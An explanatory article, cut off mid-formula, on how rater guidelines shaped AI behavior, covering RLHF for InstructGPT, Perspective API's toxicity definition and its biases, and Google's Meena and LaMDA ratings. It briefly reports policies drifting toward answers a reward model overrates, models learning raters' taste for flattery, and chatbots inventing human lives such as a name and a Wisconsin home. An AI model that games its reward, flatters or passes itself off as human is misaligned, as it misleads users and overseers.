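# Rater guidelines as the first written specifications of AI behavior

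## How instructions to raters become model behavior

Rater guidelines are written instructions for raters, the people an AI company pays to judge, rank or write outputs for a language model. Companies also call these people labelers, annotators, reviewers, crowdworkers or tutors. Companies used these guidelines to describe how a model should behave before they wrote documents addressed to the model itself. The model learned from the judgments raters made after reading the guidelines, without reading the guidelines itself. It did so mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which engineers train a second model to predict the raters' judgments, then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

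*How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI's post on how it shaped ChatGPT, gives "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its broader guidance to raters, alongside narrower rules such as a ban on completing requests for illegal content. The guidelines themselves were more detailed, and Fortune (2023) reported that a section on "culture war" topics named abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. Raters still had to decide whether a topic was controversial and whether an answer took a position on it. OpenAI wrote that it could not predict every input, so it did not write detailed instructions for each one and relied on the model to generalize from the ratings.

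### From the guideline to the policy

Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal, and the model produces two answers. Answer A only sets out the main arguments on each side, while answer B argues for one side. A rater following the guideline picks A. A judgment that one output is better than another for the same prompt is called a comparison, and RLHF uses many thousands of them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model that came before ChatGPT. In the first stage, raters write demonstrations, which are the answers they would want the model to give, and engineers train the model to imitate them by raising the probability of each successive word. For the abortion question, a rater would write something like answer A. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. A demonstration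 carries far more information than a comparison, because it is a whole text, while a choice between two answers provides at most one bit. But a demonstration includes no rejected version, so the model gets no direct sign of what the writer was avoiding.

Next, raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. To save time, OpenAI showed each rater between four and nine answers at once. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The engineers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. That number estimates how much the raters would have liked a given answer to a given prompt.

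The last stage involves no raters. The policy, which is the model being trained, answers about 31,000 prompts that have no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score well. Without a penalty, this training tends to push the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, so OpenAI subtracted one that grew as the policy moved away from the imitation-trained model it started from. The policy is trained to maximize r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy's probability of giving that answer, π₀ is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

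One shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes. The instruction still reaches the policy only through the raters' choices.

The method is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and were told to "select the one in which better things happen", with a line or two on what counted as better in each game. For the driving game Enduro, there were two alternative instructions. One was to favor passing as many cars as possible, and the other, for an "even mode", was to favor staying level with the other cars. The game was the same in both cases, and the researchers had blacked out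 the score and the speedometer. The Atari agents took in small images of the screen and could not read text, so they could learn whether to race or keep pace only from people's choices between clips. About an hour of human feedback taught an agent to drive with the flow of traffic.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025) reports in the regularly updated textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models now write most of the demonstrations, while the leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

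### The comparison loss

The reward model turns each answer into a number. For a given comparison, let r_w be the number for the answer that won and r_l the number for the answer that lost. Engineers adjust the reward model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the difference between two rewards into a probability. Lambert derives the formula from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired contests. Each item has a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns that fraction into σ(r_i − r_j). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings, in which the difference between two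 chess players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

| Reward gap (winner minus loser) | Predicted chance that the rater picks the winner | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Suppose the reward model initially gives both answers on abortion a reward of 0.4. The gap is 0, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. The rater chose A, so training raises A's reward and lowers B's. Once A's reward is 0.9 and B's is −0.1, the gap is 1, the predicted chance is about 73%, and the loss is down to 0.31. Widening the gap further reduces the loss by smaller and smaller amounts.

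If several raters judge the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance that A is preferred equals the share of raters who chose A. If three out of four choose A, the best gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which gives a predicted chance of 75%. If the raters split evenly, the best gap is 0, whether they found the two answers equally good and picked at random, or half of them thought B had broken the rule while the other half saw no controversy in the question.

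Raters also make simple mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted chance that the person picks the higher-scoring option at 95%, however large the difference in scores. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues give for InstructGPT has no such allowance.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so rewards of 7 and 6 produce the same loss as rewards of 1 and 0, and no reward level marks an answer as acceptable. OpenAI set the zero point afterwards, by shifting the scale until the raters' own demonstrations averaged 0. Because the loss uses only relative rewards, it is poorly suited to an instruction worded as a prohibition. If both answers take a position on abortion when the instructions forbid it, the rater still ranks one above the other, perhaps because it is better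 written, and the comparison doesn't record that both broke the rule.

### What the label leaves out

The training data for each comparison consist of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which one the rater chose. They include neither the instruction that decided the choice nor the rater's reason.

Suppose Answer A, besides being neutral, was longer and more polite than B and neatly laid out in bullet points. One rater picks it for its neutrality. Another has forgotten the guideline on neutrality and picks it because it looks thorough. Their choices produce identical records. The reward model will learn any feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones across the whole data set, so it will learn the rule about controversial topics only if that rule decides enough comparisons and not too many other features correlate with neutrality.

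In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from large collections of comparisons, the researchers repeatedly found pairs that even trained raters could not confidently decide. Reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on accidental cues such as the format of the text. Writing out beforehand what each preference was about helped the researchers keep conflicting pairs apart. Lambert adds that raters have biases that the labeling criteria often don't cover, including a preference for flattery and agreement, and that the model learns these too.

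OpenAI did collect something closer to reasons. Its form for InstructGPT had boxes for whether an answer "expresses opinion" or "expresses moral judgment", labels that nearly restate the rule on controversial topics. But the loss for the reward model uses only the rankings. When the finished model hedged on simple questions, Ouyang and colleagues had to guess at the cause, and they suspected the instruction that raters reward epistemic humility.

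### Classifiers, and whether raters agree

A company can also have raters apply the rule to single answers, marking whether each one takes a position on a controversial topic. Engineers then train a classifier to predict those labels. When a user asks something, the system can generate several candidate answers, discard those the classifier flags, and rank the rest. This method preserves more of the rule because each label applies to a named criterion, though the labels on borderline cases still depend on how raters interpret the rule.

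Google collected labels of this sort for its dialogue model LaMDA. According to *LaMDA* (2022), three crowdworkers judged each response against written safety objectives, and Google used the results to train and evaluate the model for safety. Google also had four experts judge 100 conversations and name the objective behind each judgment, then used their answers as a reference set for checking the crowdworkers. Raters can therefore record their reasons, but doing so takes more of an expert's time.

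The agreement rate is how often two raters give the same judgment on the same item. For example, two raters might mark each of ten answers as "neutral" or "takes a position". If they both mark four as neutral and four as taking a position, and differ on the other two, their agreement rate is 80%.

That figure ignores luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for it by comparing the disagreement observed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

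alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The two raters gave 20 marks in all, ten of each kind. Two marks drawn at random from those 20 would differ about 53% of the time. The raters differed on 20% of the answers, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or about 0.62. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

In a sample where nearly every answer is neutral, the raters might both mark eight as neutral and differ on the other two. The agreement rate is still 80%, but only two of the 20 marks are "takes a position". Two random marks would differ only about 19% of the time, slightly less than the raters' 20%, so alpha is slightly below 0. The raters never agree on which answer broke the rule. This often happens with rules against rare behavior, so a high agreement rate on them may mean very little. Social scientists commonly rely on data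 with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw tentative conclusions down to about 0.67.

The raters whose judgments trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each judgment had been a choice between two answers, with chance agreement at 50%, that rate would correspond to an alpha of around 0.45. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so nobody could tell whether a second rater would have chosen differently on those.

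How much disagreement matters depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. "Avoid taking a position on controversial topics" reads most naturally as an instruction for the first role. OpenAI made the rule, so a rater who applies it differently from OpenAI has made an error, and low agreement is a problem to fix with clearer instructions. If the raters are supposed to represent what the public finds controversial, their disagreement is part of the finding, and averaging it away loses information. Companies have seldom stated which role they had in mind.

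Even if raters agreed, their answers might not be stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled view and form one on the spot from the wording and the context. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

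### Three readers

A behavior specification is any text that sets out how a model should behave. It can have three kinds of reader, who each use it differently.

Raters read the guidelines to get through a queue of judgments. Companies usually buy this work from data vendors, which recruit and manage the raters. Lambert describes the instructions that buyer and vendor agree on as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Raters can also ask what a line means. OpenAI held weekly meetings with its raters to take questions and clarify the guidance, so part of the specification was never in the document.

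Developers can put the guidelines into a model's training data or into its input while it works. They can also have a model apply the rules and compare answers in place of the raters, which is known as AI feedback. In either case a model processes the wording itself, so a line such as the one on controversial topics can affect an answer without a human rater first choosing between answers.

The public reads a specification to learn what a company intends and to check whether the product matches it. OpenAI now publishes its Model Spec for this purpose, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists users, developers, researchers and policymakers among the spec's intended readers. Publishing a specification does not make a model follow it. Lambert points out that companies put different amounts of effort into making their models comply, and that outsiders cannot see these differences.

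For most of the period from the first toxicity definitions of the 2010s to the early chatbots, only raters read the guidelines. The company wrote the rules, raters applied them, and the model was trained on their ratings. The public saw the resulting behavior and had to guess at the rules. Lambert lists two questions as still open: whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values, and whether models end up behaving as the instructions specified. Outsiders cannot measure the second because companies keep the process closed. Both questions are part of a larger one about what happens to a specification when only raters read it, which the surviving guidelines make it possible to examine.

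## Toxicity definitions for comment raters, 2015 to 2021

Years before companies hired raters to judge chatbots, researchers hired them to judge comments people had written to one another. The work began with Wikipedia, whose editors argue over articles on public discussion pages. Wikipedia's policy forbids personal attacks on these pages, but by the end of 2015 they held 63 million comments, too many for people to check. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and at Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online harassment and misinformation, had raters label a small sample and trained a classifier to label the rest.

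### The question put to raters

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) includes the question its raters answered: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Raters could mark an attack on the recipient ("you suck"), an attack on a third party ("Bob sucks"), an attack that the comment reported or quoted, another kind of attack, or none. The researchers had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among raters. That test favors a question that raters interpret the same way, even if Wikipedia's editors would interpret it differently.

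Only about 1% of randomly chosen comments contained an attack, which left too few examples to train on. The researchers therefore added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and about 17% of those were attacks. At least ten raters judged each of the 115,737 comments in the combined sample, for a total of more than a million judgments. The researchers tested raters as they worked and removed anyone who answered fewer than 70% of the test questions correctly. Even so, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among raters, was 0.45, well below the usual minimum of 0.67. Other studies of online abuse had found similar levels.

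Wulczyn and colleagues tried training the classifier on the majority verdict and on the share of raters who saw an attack. A comment that seven of ten raters called an attack was labeled "attack" under the first method and 0.7 under the second. Training on the share, which preserved the raters' disagreement, worked better even at predicting the majority verdict, presumably because a comment that all ten raters call an attack differs from one that splits them six to four. The finished classifier predicted the pooled verdict of ten raters slightly better than the pooled votes of three other raters did.

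To count attacks, the researchers chose a cutoff at which the number of wrongly flagged comments would equal the number of missed attacks, so the errors would cancel out in the total. At that cutoff, 63% of the flagged comments were attacks, and the classifier caught 63% of all attacks. This is accurate enough for estimating how common attacks are, but much less suitable for deciding what to do about a particular comment, since more than a third of the flags are wrong. The paper ends with another concern, "who defines the truth for the property in question?", because the researchers knew little about their 4,053 raters, who might not see an attack where Wikipedia's editors would.

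### The definition of toxicity

In 2017 Jigsaw launched Perspective API, a free service that scored comments for websites and their moderators. Its main score was for toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ...".

The earlier question was about what a comment contained, but this definition also requires raters to imagine a reader and predict whether that person would leave the discussion. The concern about people leaving had some basis. *Ex Machina* cites a Wikimedia survey in which 54% of people who had experienced online harassment said they participated less in the project where it happened.

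It is less clear whether a comment must meet both halves of the definition, being rude and being likely to drive people away. A rude joke between friends may drive nobody away, while a polite comment that raises a settled point for the fifth time may drive everyone away. Under Jigsaw's published wording, neither comment need be toxic. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found that the instructions to raters joined the two halves with "or", so either was enough for the label. The classifier therefore learned a broader notion of toxicity than the one Jigsaw showed its users. An early project page from Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, also uses "or", describing toxic comments as ones people had called toxic "or likely to make them leave a conversation".

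Raters also had to predict a comment's effect on a discussion without seeing the discussion. For Civil Comments, a large set of comments from news sites that Jigsaw had raters label, raters could not see the comment being answered, according to the dataset notes from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Their predictions may often be wrong. Hartmann and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, which suggests that nasty exchanges keep some readers around even if they drive others away.

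Perspective also scored narrower attributes, which Jigsaw defined in one sentence each: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Hartmann and colleagues complain that these definitions don't distinguish the attributes or explain how they combine to make up toxicity. Researchers often used the identity attack score as a stand-in for hate speech, and some used the toxicity score instead, although a comment can be rude without referring to anyone's race or religion. In a set of Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition, a subtype label meant that most raters had assigned it, but the labels did not record the size of the majority.

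### What a score of 0.8 means

Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion of a rival classifier, says that the score shows "how likely it is that a reader would perceive the comment" as having the attribute in question. A toxicity score of 0.8 is thus a prediction that about eight in ten readers would call the comment toxic. The classifier learns to make these predictions from raters' votes. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that most of the Civil Comments had three to ten raters each, and that if seven in ten called a comment toxic, a model might learn to predict 70% for it. For a new comment, which has no votes, the classifier estimates the share from the wording.

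The score doesn't measure severity. A mild insult that everyone recognizes can score higher than a vicious remark that half the readers miss.

Nor is it the chance that a flagged comment on a given website really is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. Suppose that in such a set four out of five comments scoring 0.8 are toxic. A score of 0.8 is then four times as common among toxic comments as among the others. On a forum where only one comment in 100 is toxic, the non-toxic ones outnumber the toxic ones by 99 to 1, and the share of toxic comments among those scoring 0.8 is

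(4 × 1) / (4 × 1 + 1 × 99) ≈ 4%

This assumes that the forum's toxic and harmless comments resemble those in Jigsaw's set, and real forums will differ. Even so, the same number can be correct four times out of five in one place and rarely in another.

Conversation AI advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors, and suggested using their scores to help human moderators choose what to review. Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for news sites' comment software, nevertheless warned commenters and rejected comments that scored above a threshold, 0.8 by default.

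### Identity terms and dialect

Fortune (2017) reported that Jigsaw's public demo rated "I am a gay black woman" as toxic but gave "I am a man" a very low score. Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw published their own analysis of the problem in 2018, in which harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity.

A second audit of the training data found that neither the raters nor their instructions were at fault. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that most of the comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, and that raters had labeled them correctly. The classifier then learned to treat the identity words themselves as signs of toxicity. Rewording the definition would not have prevented this, because the error came from the choice of comments.

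Jigsaw therefore changed the data to fix the problem. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on Perspective, says in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Jigsaw added examples of words such as "gay" and "Muslim" in harmless contexts, tested the model for this kind of bias and published the results. It also ran a public competition to reduce the bias. Results varied by language. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that a harmless comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

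Toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, in which some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues tested whether the raters' instructions contributed to this. They told some raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, or asked them to consider the writer's likely race. Those raters were less likely to call such tweets offensive than raters who saw only the text of the same tweets. Leaving the speaker out of a guideline therefore affects some ratings, though not obviously, because raters usually fall back on what they find normal.

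Toxicity labels also depend on who the raters are. Research listed by Jigsaw found that raters' identities made a statistically significant difference to their labels on comments about identity. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Outsiders can measure such disparities in Perspective but can't trace them to their source, because Jigsaw did not document who its raters were.

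### From comments to language models

Vasserman told Tech Brew that Jigsaw had built Perspective for conversations between people. By 2023 Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate language models. No one rewrote the toxicity definition for this purpose, so a standard for what commenters should not write also became one for models.

The benchmark *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) did the most to bring this about. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. Five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each wrote 25 continuations per prompt, which were scored by Perspective rather than human raters. The researchers also compared Perspective with their own judgment,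 and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 passages by GPT-2.

When the prompt was itself toxic, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts 87% of the time. For harmless prompts, the figure was 50%. If each continuation had the same, independent chance of being toxic, a chance of about 2.7% would be enough to give 50%. Counting the worst of 25 also means that a classifier that scores certain words too high has 25 chances to label a harmless continuation toxic.

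Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking a list of swear words only lowered the rate for harmless prompts from 48% to 43%. Training the model further on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%. They traced part of the toxicity to the original training data, in which Perspective rated 4.3% of documents as toxic.

The benchmark depended on Perspective, a classifier that Jigsaw could change at any time. Jigsaw did change it, while the written definition of toxicity stayed the same. In a 2023 study that Hartmann and colleagues describe, researchers rescored the prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts almost in half. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark.

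### Training on the definition

Perspective can be used to remove toxic text from a model's training data as well as to find it in the model's output. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried this at DeepMind with a 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained one version on a large collection of web pages and three more on copies filtered with increasingly strict limits on the toxicity score.

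| Highest score allowed in training data | Documents kept | Toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Harmless prompts with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Raters judged comments, a classifier learned from their labels, and its scores determined which documents were used to train the language model. The raters' definition of toxicity therefore shaped the model without comparisons or a reward model. Adding a second filter, which had the model try up to four times for a continuation with a very low toxicity score, reduced the toxicity rate for harmless prompts to between 1% and 5%.

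With scores that low, the researchers wanted to know whether people would notice the improvement. They gave raters a slightly adapted version of Perspective's own instructions and asked whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. At least three people rated each sample, and their agreement (an alpha of 0.48) was close to that of the Wikipedia raters. The raters agreed with Perspective that the filtered models were less toxic on average. But after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as probably toxic seemed harmless to them. Among the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay", so the correlation that Jigsaw had found in its comment data was now distorting the measurement of language models.

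Filtering also affected how well the models predicted text by or about different groups. Welbl and colleagues found that the strictest filter made predictions worse overall, to about the level of an unfiltered model a third of the size. Predictions worsened more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for tweets in African American English than in white-aligned English. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, and filtering worsened those predictions most. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) ran similar tests with other detoxification methods and also found that predictions worsened on non-toxic tweets.

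Perspective's scores also differed from human ratings on dialect. Perspective classified the unfiltered model's continuations of tweets as toxic more often when the tweets were in African American English than when they were in white-aligned English. Human raters found little difference between the two.

The DeepMind raters did not receive the notes on race and dialect that Sap's team had tested. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a language model has no identity, so they did not think it safe for one to use slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. This rule depends on who is speaking, and it holds a model to a stricter standard than a person. It appears in the paper's discussion of ethics but not in the definition of toxicity.

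The clause about leaving fits a language model even less well, because there is no discussion to leave when a program is only completing a sentence. *GLaM*, a 2021 paper on a Google language model, still used Perspective. It paraphrased Perspective's standard as text that is "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make people want to leave a conversation", restoring the "or" from the raters' instructions.

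A larger limitation is that the definition only describes a harm. That is enough for a moderator deciding whether to remove a comment, but it doesn't specify what makes a model's answer good, so a courteous reply that is false or useless can get a perfect score. OpenAI nevertheless reused the definition when it had raters check InstructGPT's outputs for toxicity. DeepMind researchers working on the chatbot Sparrow objected that "toxicity" was too broad a term.

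Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They object most strongly to using it for both on the same model. If the filter wrongly removes a community's way of speaking, the model will rarely write that way, and an evaluation with the same classifier will count that absence as an improvement.

### The end of Perspective

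Perspective is still in service in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31 as its last day. Jigsaw says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, over 1,000 partners have used Perspective almost two billion times a day. Jigsaw names no successor and offers no direct help with moving to another tool, though it mentions that Perspective has inspired several.

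Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements made with it. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text and asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and rater guidelines. Some of the alternatives still use Perspective's definition of toxicity, including Detoxify, the most common open one, which was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of forum software, Perspective's users are advised to switch to a general language model.

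Newer moderation models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from the prompt. A website's operator can define what is unacceptable, include the sender's identity or the rest of the conversation if relevant, and quickly change the wording without retraining raters. Whoever writes the prompt, rather than Jigsaw, is now responsible for the definition's wording.

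## Google's ratings for Meena and LaMDA, 2020 to 2022

When Google's researchers built Meena, a chatbot meant to talk about any subject, they needed a way to tell good replies from dull or confused ones, which a toxicity score can't do. In January 2020 they published the questions they had put to raters. Two years later they published a longer list for a larger chatbot, LaMDA, and this time they had also trained the model on the raters' answers.

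### Two questions about Meena

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked raters to use common sense to judge whether each of Meena's replies made sense, and to reject anything "confusing, illogical, out of context, or factually wrong". If a reply made sense, raters then judged whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" is not a specific reply to "I love tennis", because it would fit dozens of other conversations, but "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific.

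The researchers asked raters about specificity because a bot can make sense by saying almost nothing. To show this, they wrote GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of GenericBot's replies sensible and none specific, while they found 62% of replies sensible for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. Google's main measure, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), is the mean of the two percentages, so GenericBot scored 35% and DialoGPT scored 51%.

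Five raters judged each reply. They agreed on sensibleness 76% of the time, with an alpha of 0.42, and on specificity 66% of the time, with an alpha of 0.30. Both alphas are below the Wikipedia raters' 0.45. Adiwardana and colleagues considered this reasonable for subjective questions because they used the labels only to compute averages over many replies. Those averages were stable, and SSA had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across seven rounds of testing with fresh replies from the same model. But averaging doesn't remove errors that most raters share, so if most of them took "specific" to mean "long", the average would be wrong but just as stable.

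The team settled on these questions after several rounds of pilot studies, partly because raters agreed less on more subjective ones. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, objects that measures such as alpha reward removing dissenting raters or labels, and that people then mistake the resulting consensus for quality. Google's team dropped subjective questions rather than dissenting raters, but this meant the ratings could miss qualities that users noticed. Volunteers who talked to XiaoIce, a Mandarin-language chatbot designed for long-term engagement, reported that it showed empathy and personality. It scored 31%, partly because many of its replies were generic or made no sense, but also because neither question gave credit for empathy.

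In free conversation, Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. The best other chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, scored 56%. People's replies made sense 97% of the time but were specific only 75% of the time, because people also run out of ideas or lose interest.

Engineers trained Meena only to predict the next word in public social media conversations, and used these ratings to evaluate it afterwards. Versions of the model that predicted text better also got higher ratings, and differences in prediction accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. The ratings influenced Meena indirectly, because the engineers used them to compare ways of choosing a reply. Having the model write 20 candidate replies and send the most probable one raised SSA by about ten points compared with writing only one. Further changes to how it sampled words and a rule against repetition raised SSA from 72% to 79%.

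Neither question covered safety. A separate classifier removed potentially toxic replies. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) gave safety and bias as the reason for not releasing a public demo.

### Interestingness and groundedness

LaMDA had up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Its developers no longer thought it was enough for a reply to be sensible and specific, so Google added a question about interestingness. *LaMDA* gives the example of someone who asks how to throw a ball and is told to pick it up and then throw it, a reply that meets both criteria but isn't interesting. Raters were to mark a reply as interesting if it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was insightful, unexpected or witty.

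Raters judged first whether a reply was sensible, then whether it was specific, then whether it was interesting. They moved on to the next question only if they answered "yes", and Google counted each skipped question as a "no". Five raters judged each reply, which counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three said "yes".

Training on ratings raised the share of LaMDA's replies rated interesting from 15.8% to 25.7%, mainly because more replies were specific. Raters judged whether a reply was interesting only after rating it specific, and the share of specific replies rose from 49.8% to 79.0%. Among specific replies, the share rated interesting barely changed, from about 32% to about 33%.

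Raters can spot an absurd reply with common sense, but not a plausible falsehood. Google therefore measured groundedness, the share of replies making factual claims about the outside world whose claims were supported by an authoritative source. Three raters judged each reply, using a search tool to check every claim. Raters also produced training data by writing searches to check LaMDA's claims and rewriting its replies to fit the results, and the model learned to imitate both steps. In one conversation, LaMDA's draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, though he was active until the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. After two searches, LaMDA replaced the claim with one about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement.

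Claims about the speaker were exempt from this check. "I baked three cakes last week" needed no source, because LaMDA might be improvising a character. The instructions for the quality questions called the speakers "A" and "B" and did not mention that B was a program, so raters had little reason to object when B invented a past. When asked whether it had ever bullied anyone, LaMDA apologized to a girl called Heather for an insult in first grade. Meena had told people that its name was Kimberly and that it lived in Wisconsin. Inventing a life makes it easier to give specific replies. Google's researchers warned that people might mistake such systems for humans, but they did not ask raters to mark down invented human details.

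Google also had raters judge whether replies were helpful, though only for two demonstrations in which LaMDA played Mount Everest or recommended music. Raters counted a reply as helpful if they found it useful and its facts were correct when they checked them. They rated 65% of LaMDA's replies as Everest helpful, compared with 18% for the same model without training on ratings.

### The safety objectives

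For safety, Google's research team wrote "a set of rules that LaMDA responses should never violate", with 22 items under three objectives. The team said its members came from a wide variety of disciplines, cultures and professions.

| Objective | Items | Examples of what they forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid unintended results that create risks of harm | 10 | Promoting self-harm, alcohol or fireworks; instructions for human trafficking; gratuitous profanity; medical or financial advice |
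| Avoid unjust impacts on people | 8 | Slurs; comparing people to insects or disease; saying one group is less intelligent than another |
| Avoid harmful misinformation and opinions likely to incite strong disagreement | 4 | Theories that are demonstrably false; denying a well-documented violent event; taking a position for or against a political party |

The objectives on harm and unjust impacts take their wording from Google's 2018 AI Principles. In one, Google promised safety practices to "avoid unintended results that create risks of harm". In another, it promised to avoid unjust impacts on people, particularly those related to "sensitive characteristics", and listed some. LaMDA's researchers added age, caste, immigration status and veteran status, among others, to that list and left out income and political belief. The objective on misinformation has no such direct source, though Google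 also committed in the principles to making accurate information available.

The principles describe what a company will do, and a rater can't easily tell whether a single reply has an "unjust impact". The 22 items gave raters things to look for in a sentence. Some are so broad that raters probably had to narrow them. The rules classed advice about medical issues as unsafe, so telling someone with a kidney infection to see a doctor would break them as written. LaMDA gave this advice, and its developers presented the answer as an example of what safety training achieved, next to the suggestion of "Uranium" from the model without that training. They also showed LaMDA saying that two men should be allowed to marry, despite the rule against opinions likely to incite strong disagreement. The rule on financial advice was easier to follow. LaMDA gave Ford's share price but refused to say whether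 to buy when the user kept pressing.

### Who supplied the safety labels

People held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA to produce replies for labeling. Some talked about whatever they liked, some chose topics they considered sensitive, and some tried to provoke unsafe replies. Three raters then labeled each of the 48,348 replies.

Raters found 41,810 of the replies (86%) safe and 6,538 unsafe. They marked 5,570 of the unsafe replies (about 85%) as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation. These counts add up to more than 6,538 because many replies had more than one kind of problem.

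All 116 safety raters came from the United States. 41% were white, 27% Black, 15% Hispanic and 11% Asian. About a third were aged 25 to 34, 4% were 65 or older, and 77% had a college degree. The people who wrote the human side of the conversations, some of them Google employees, were less varied. In the main survey, 60% were men, 62% were white and 91% had a degree. These writers decided for themselves which topics were sensitive, so the data covered only the dangers that occurred to them. Google acknowledged that the two groups might not reflect LaMDA's users and that it had written the objectives for American society.

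### How ratings selected a reply

Google trained LaMDA itself to predict the ratings. Each training example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a rating and its value, such as "SENSIBLE 1" or "UNSAFE 0". The safety examples reduced the 22 items to the word "UNSAFE" and a digit.

In use, LaMDA writes several candidate replies. The system discards any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, then ranks the others by this formula:

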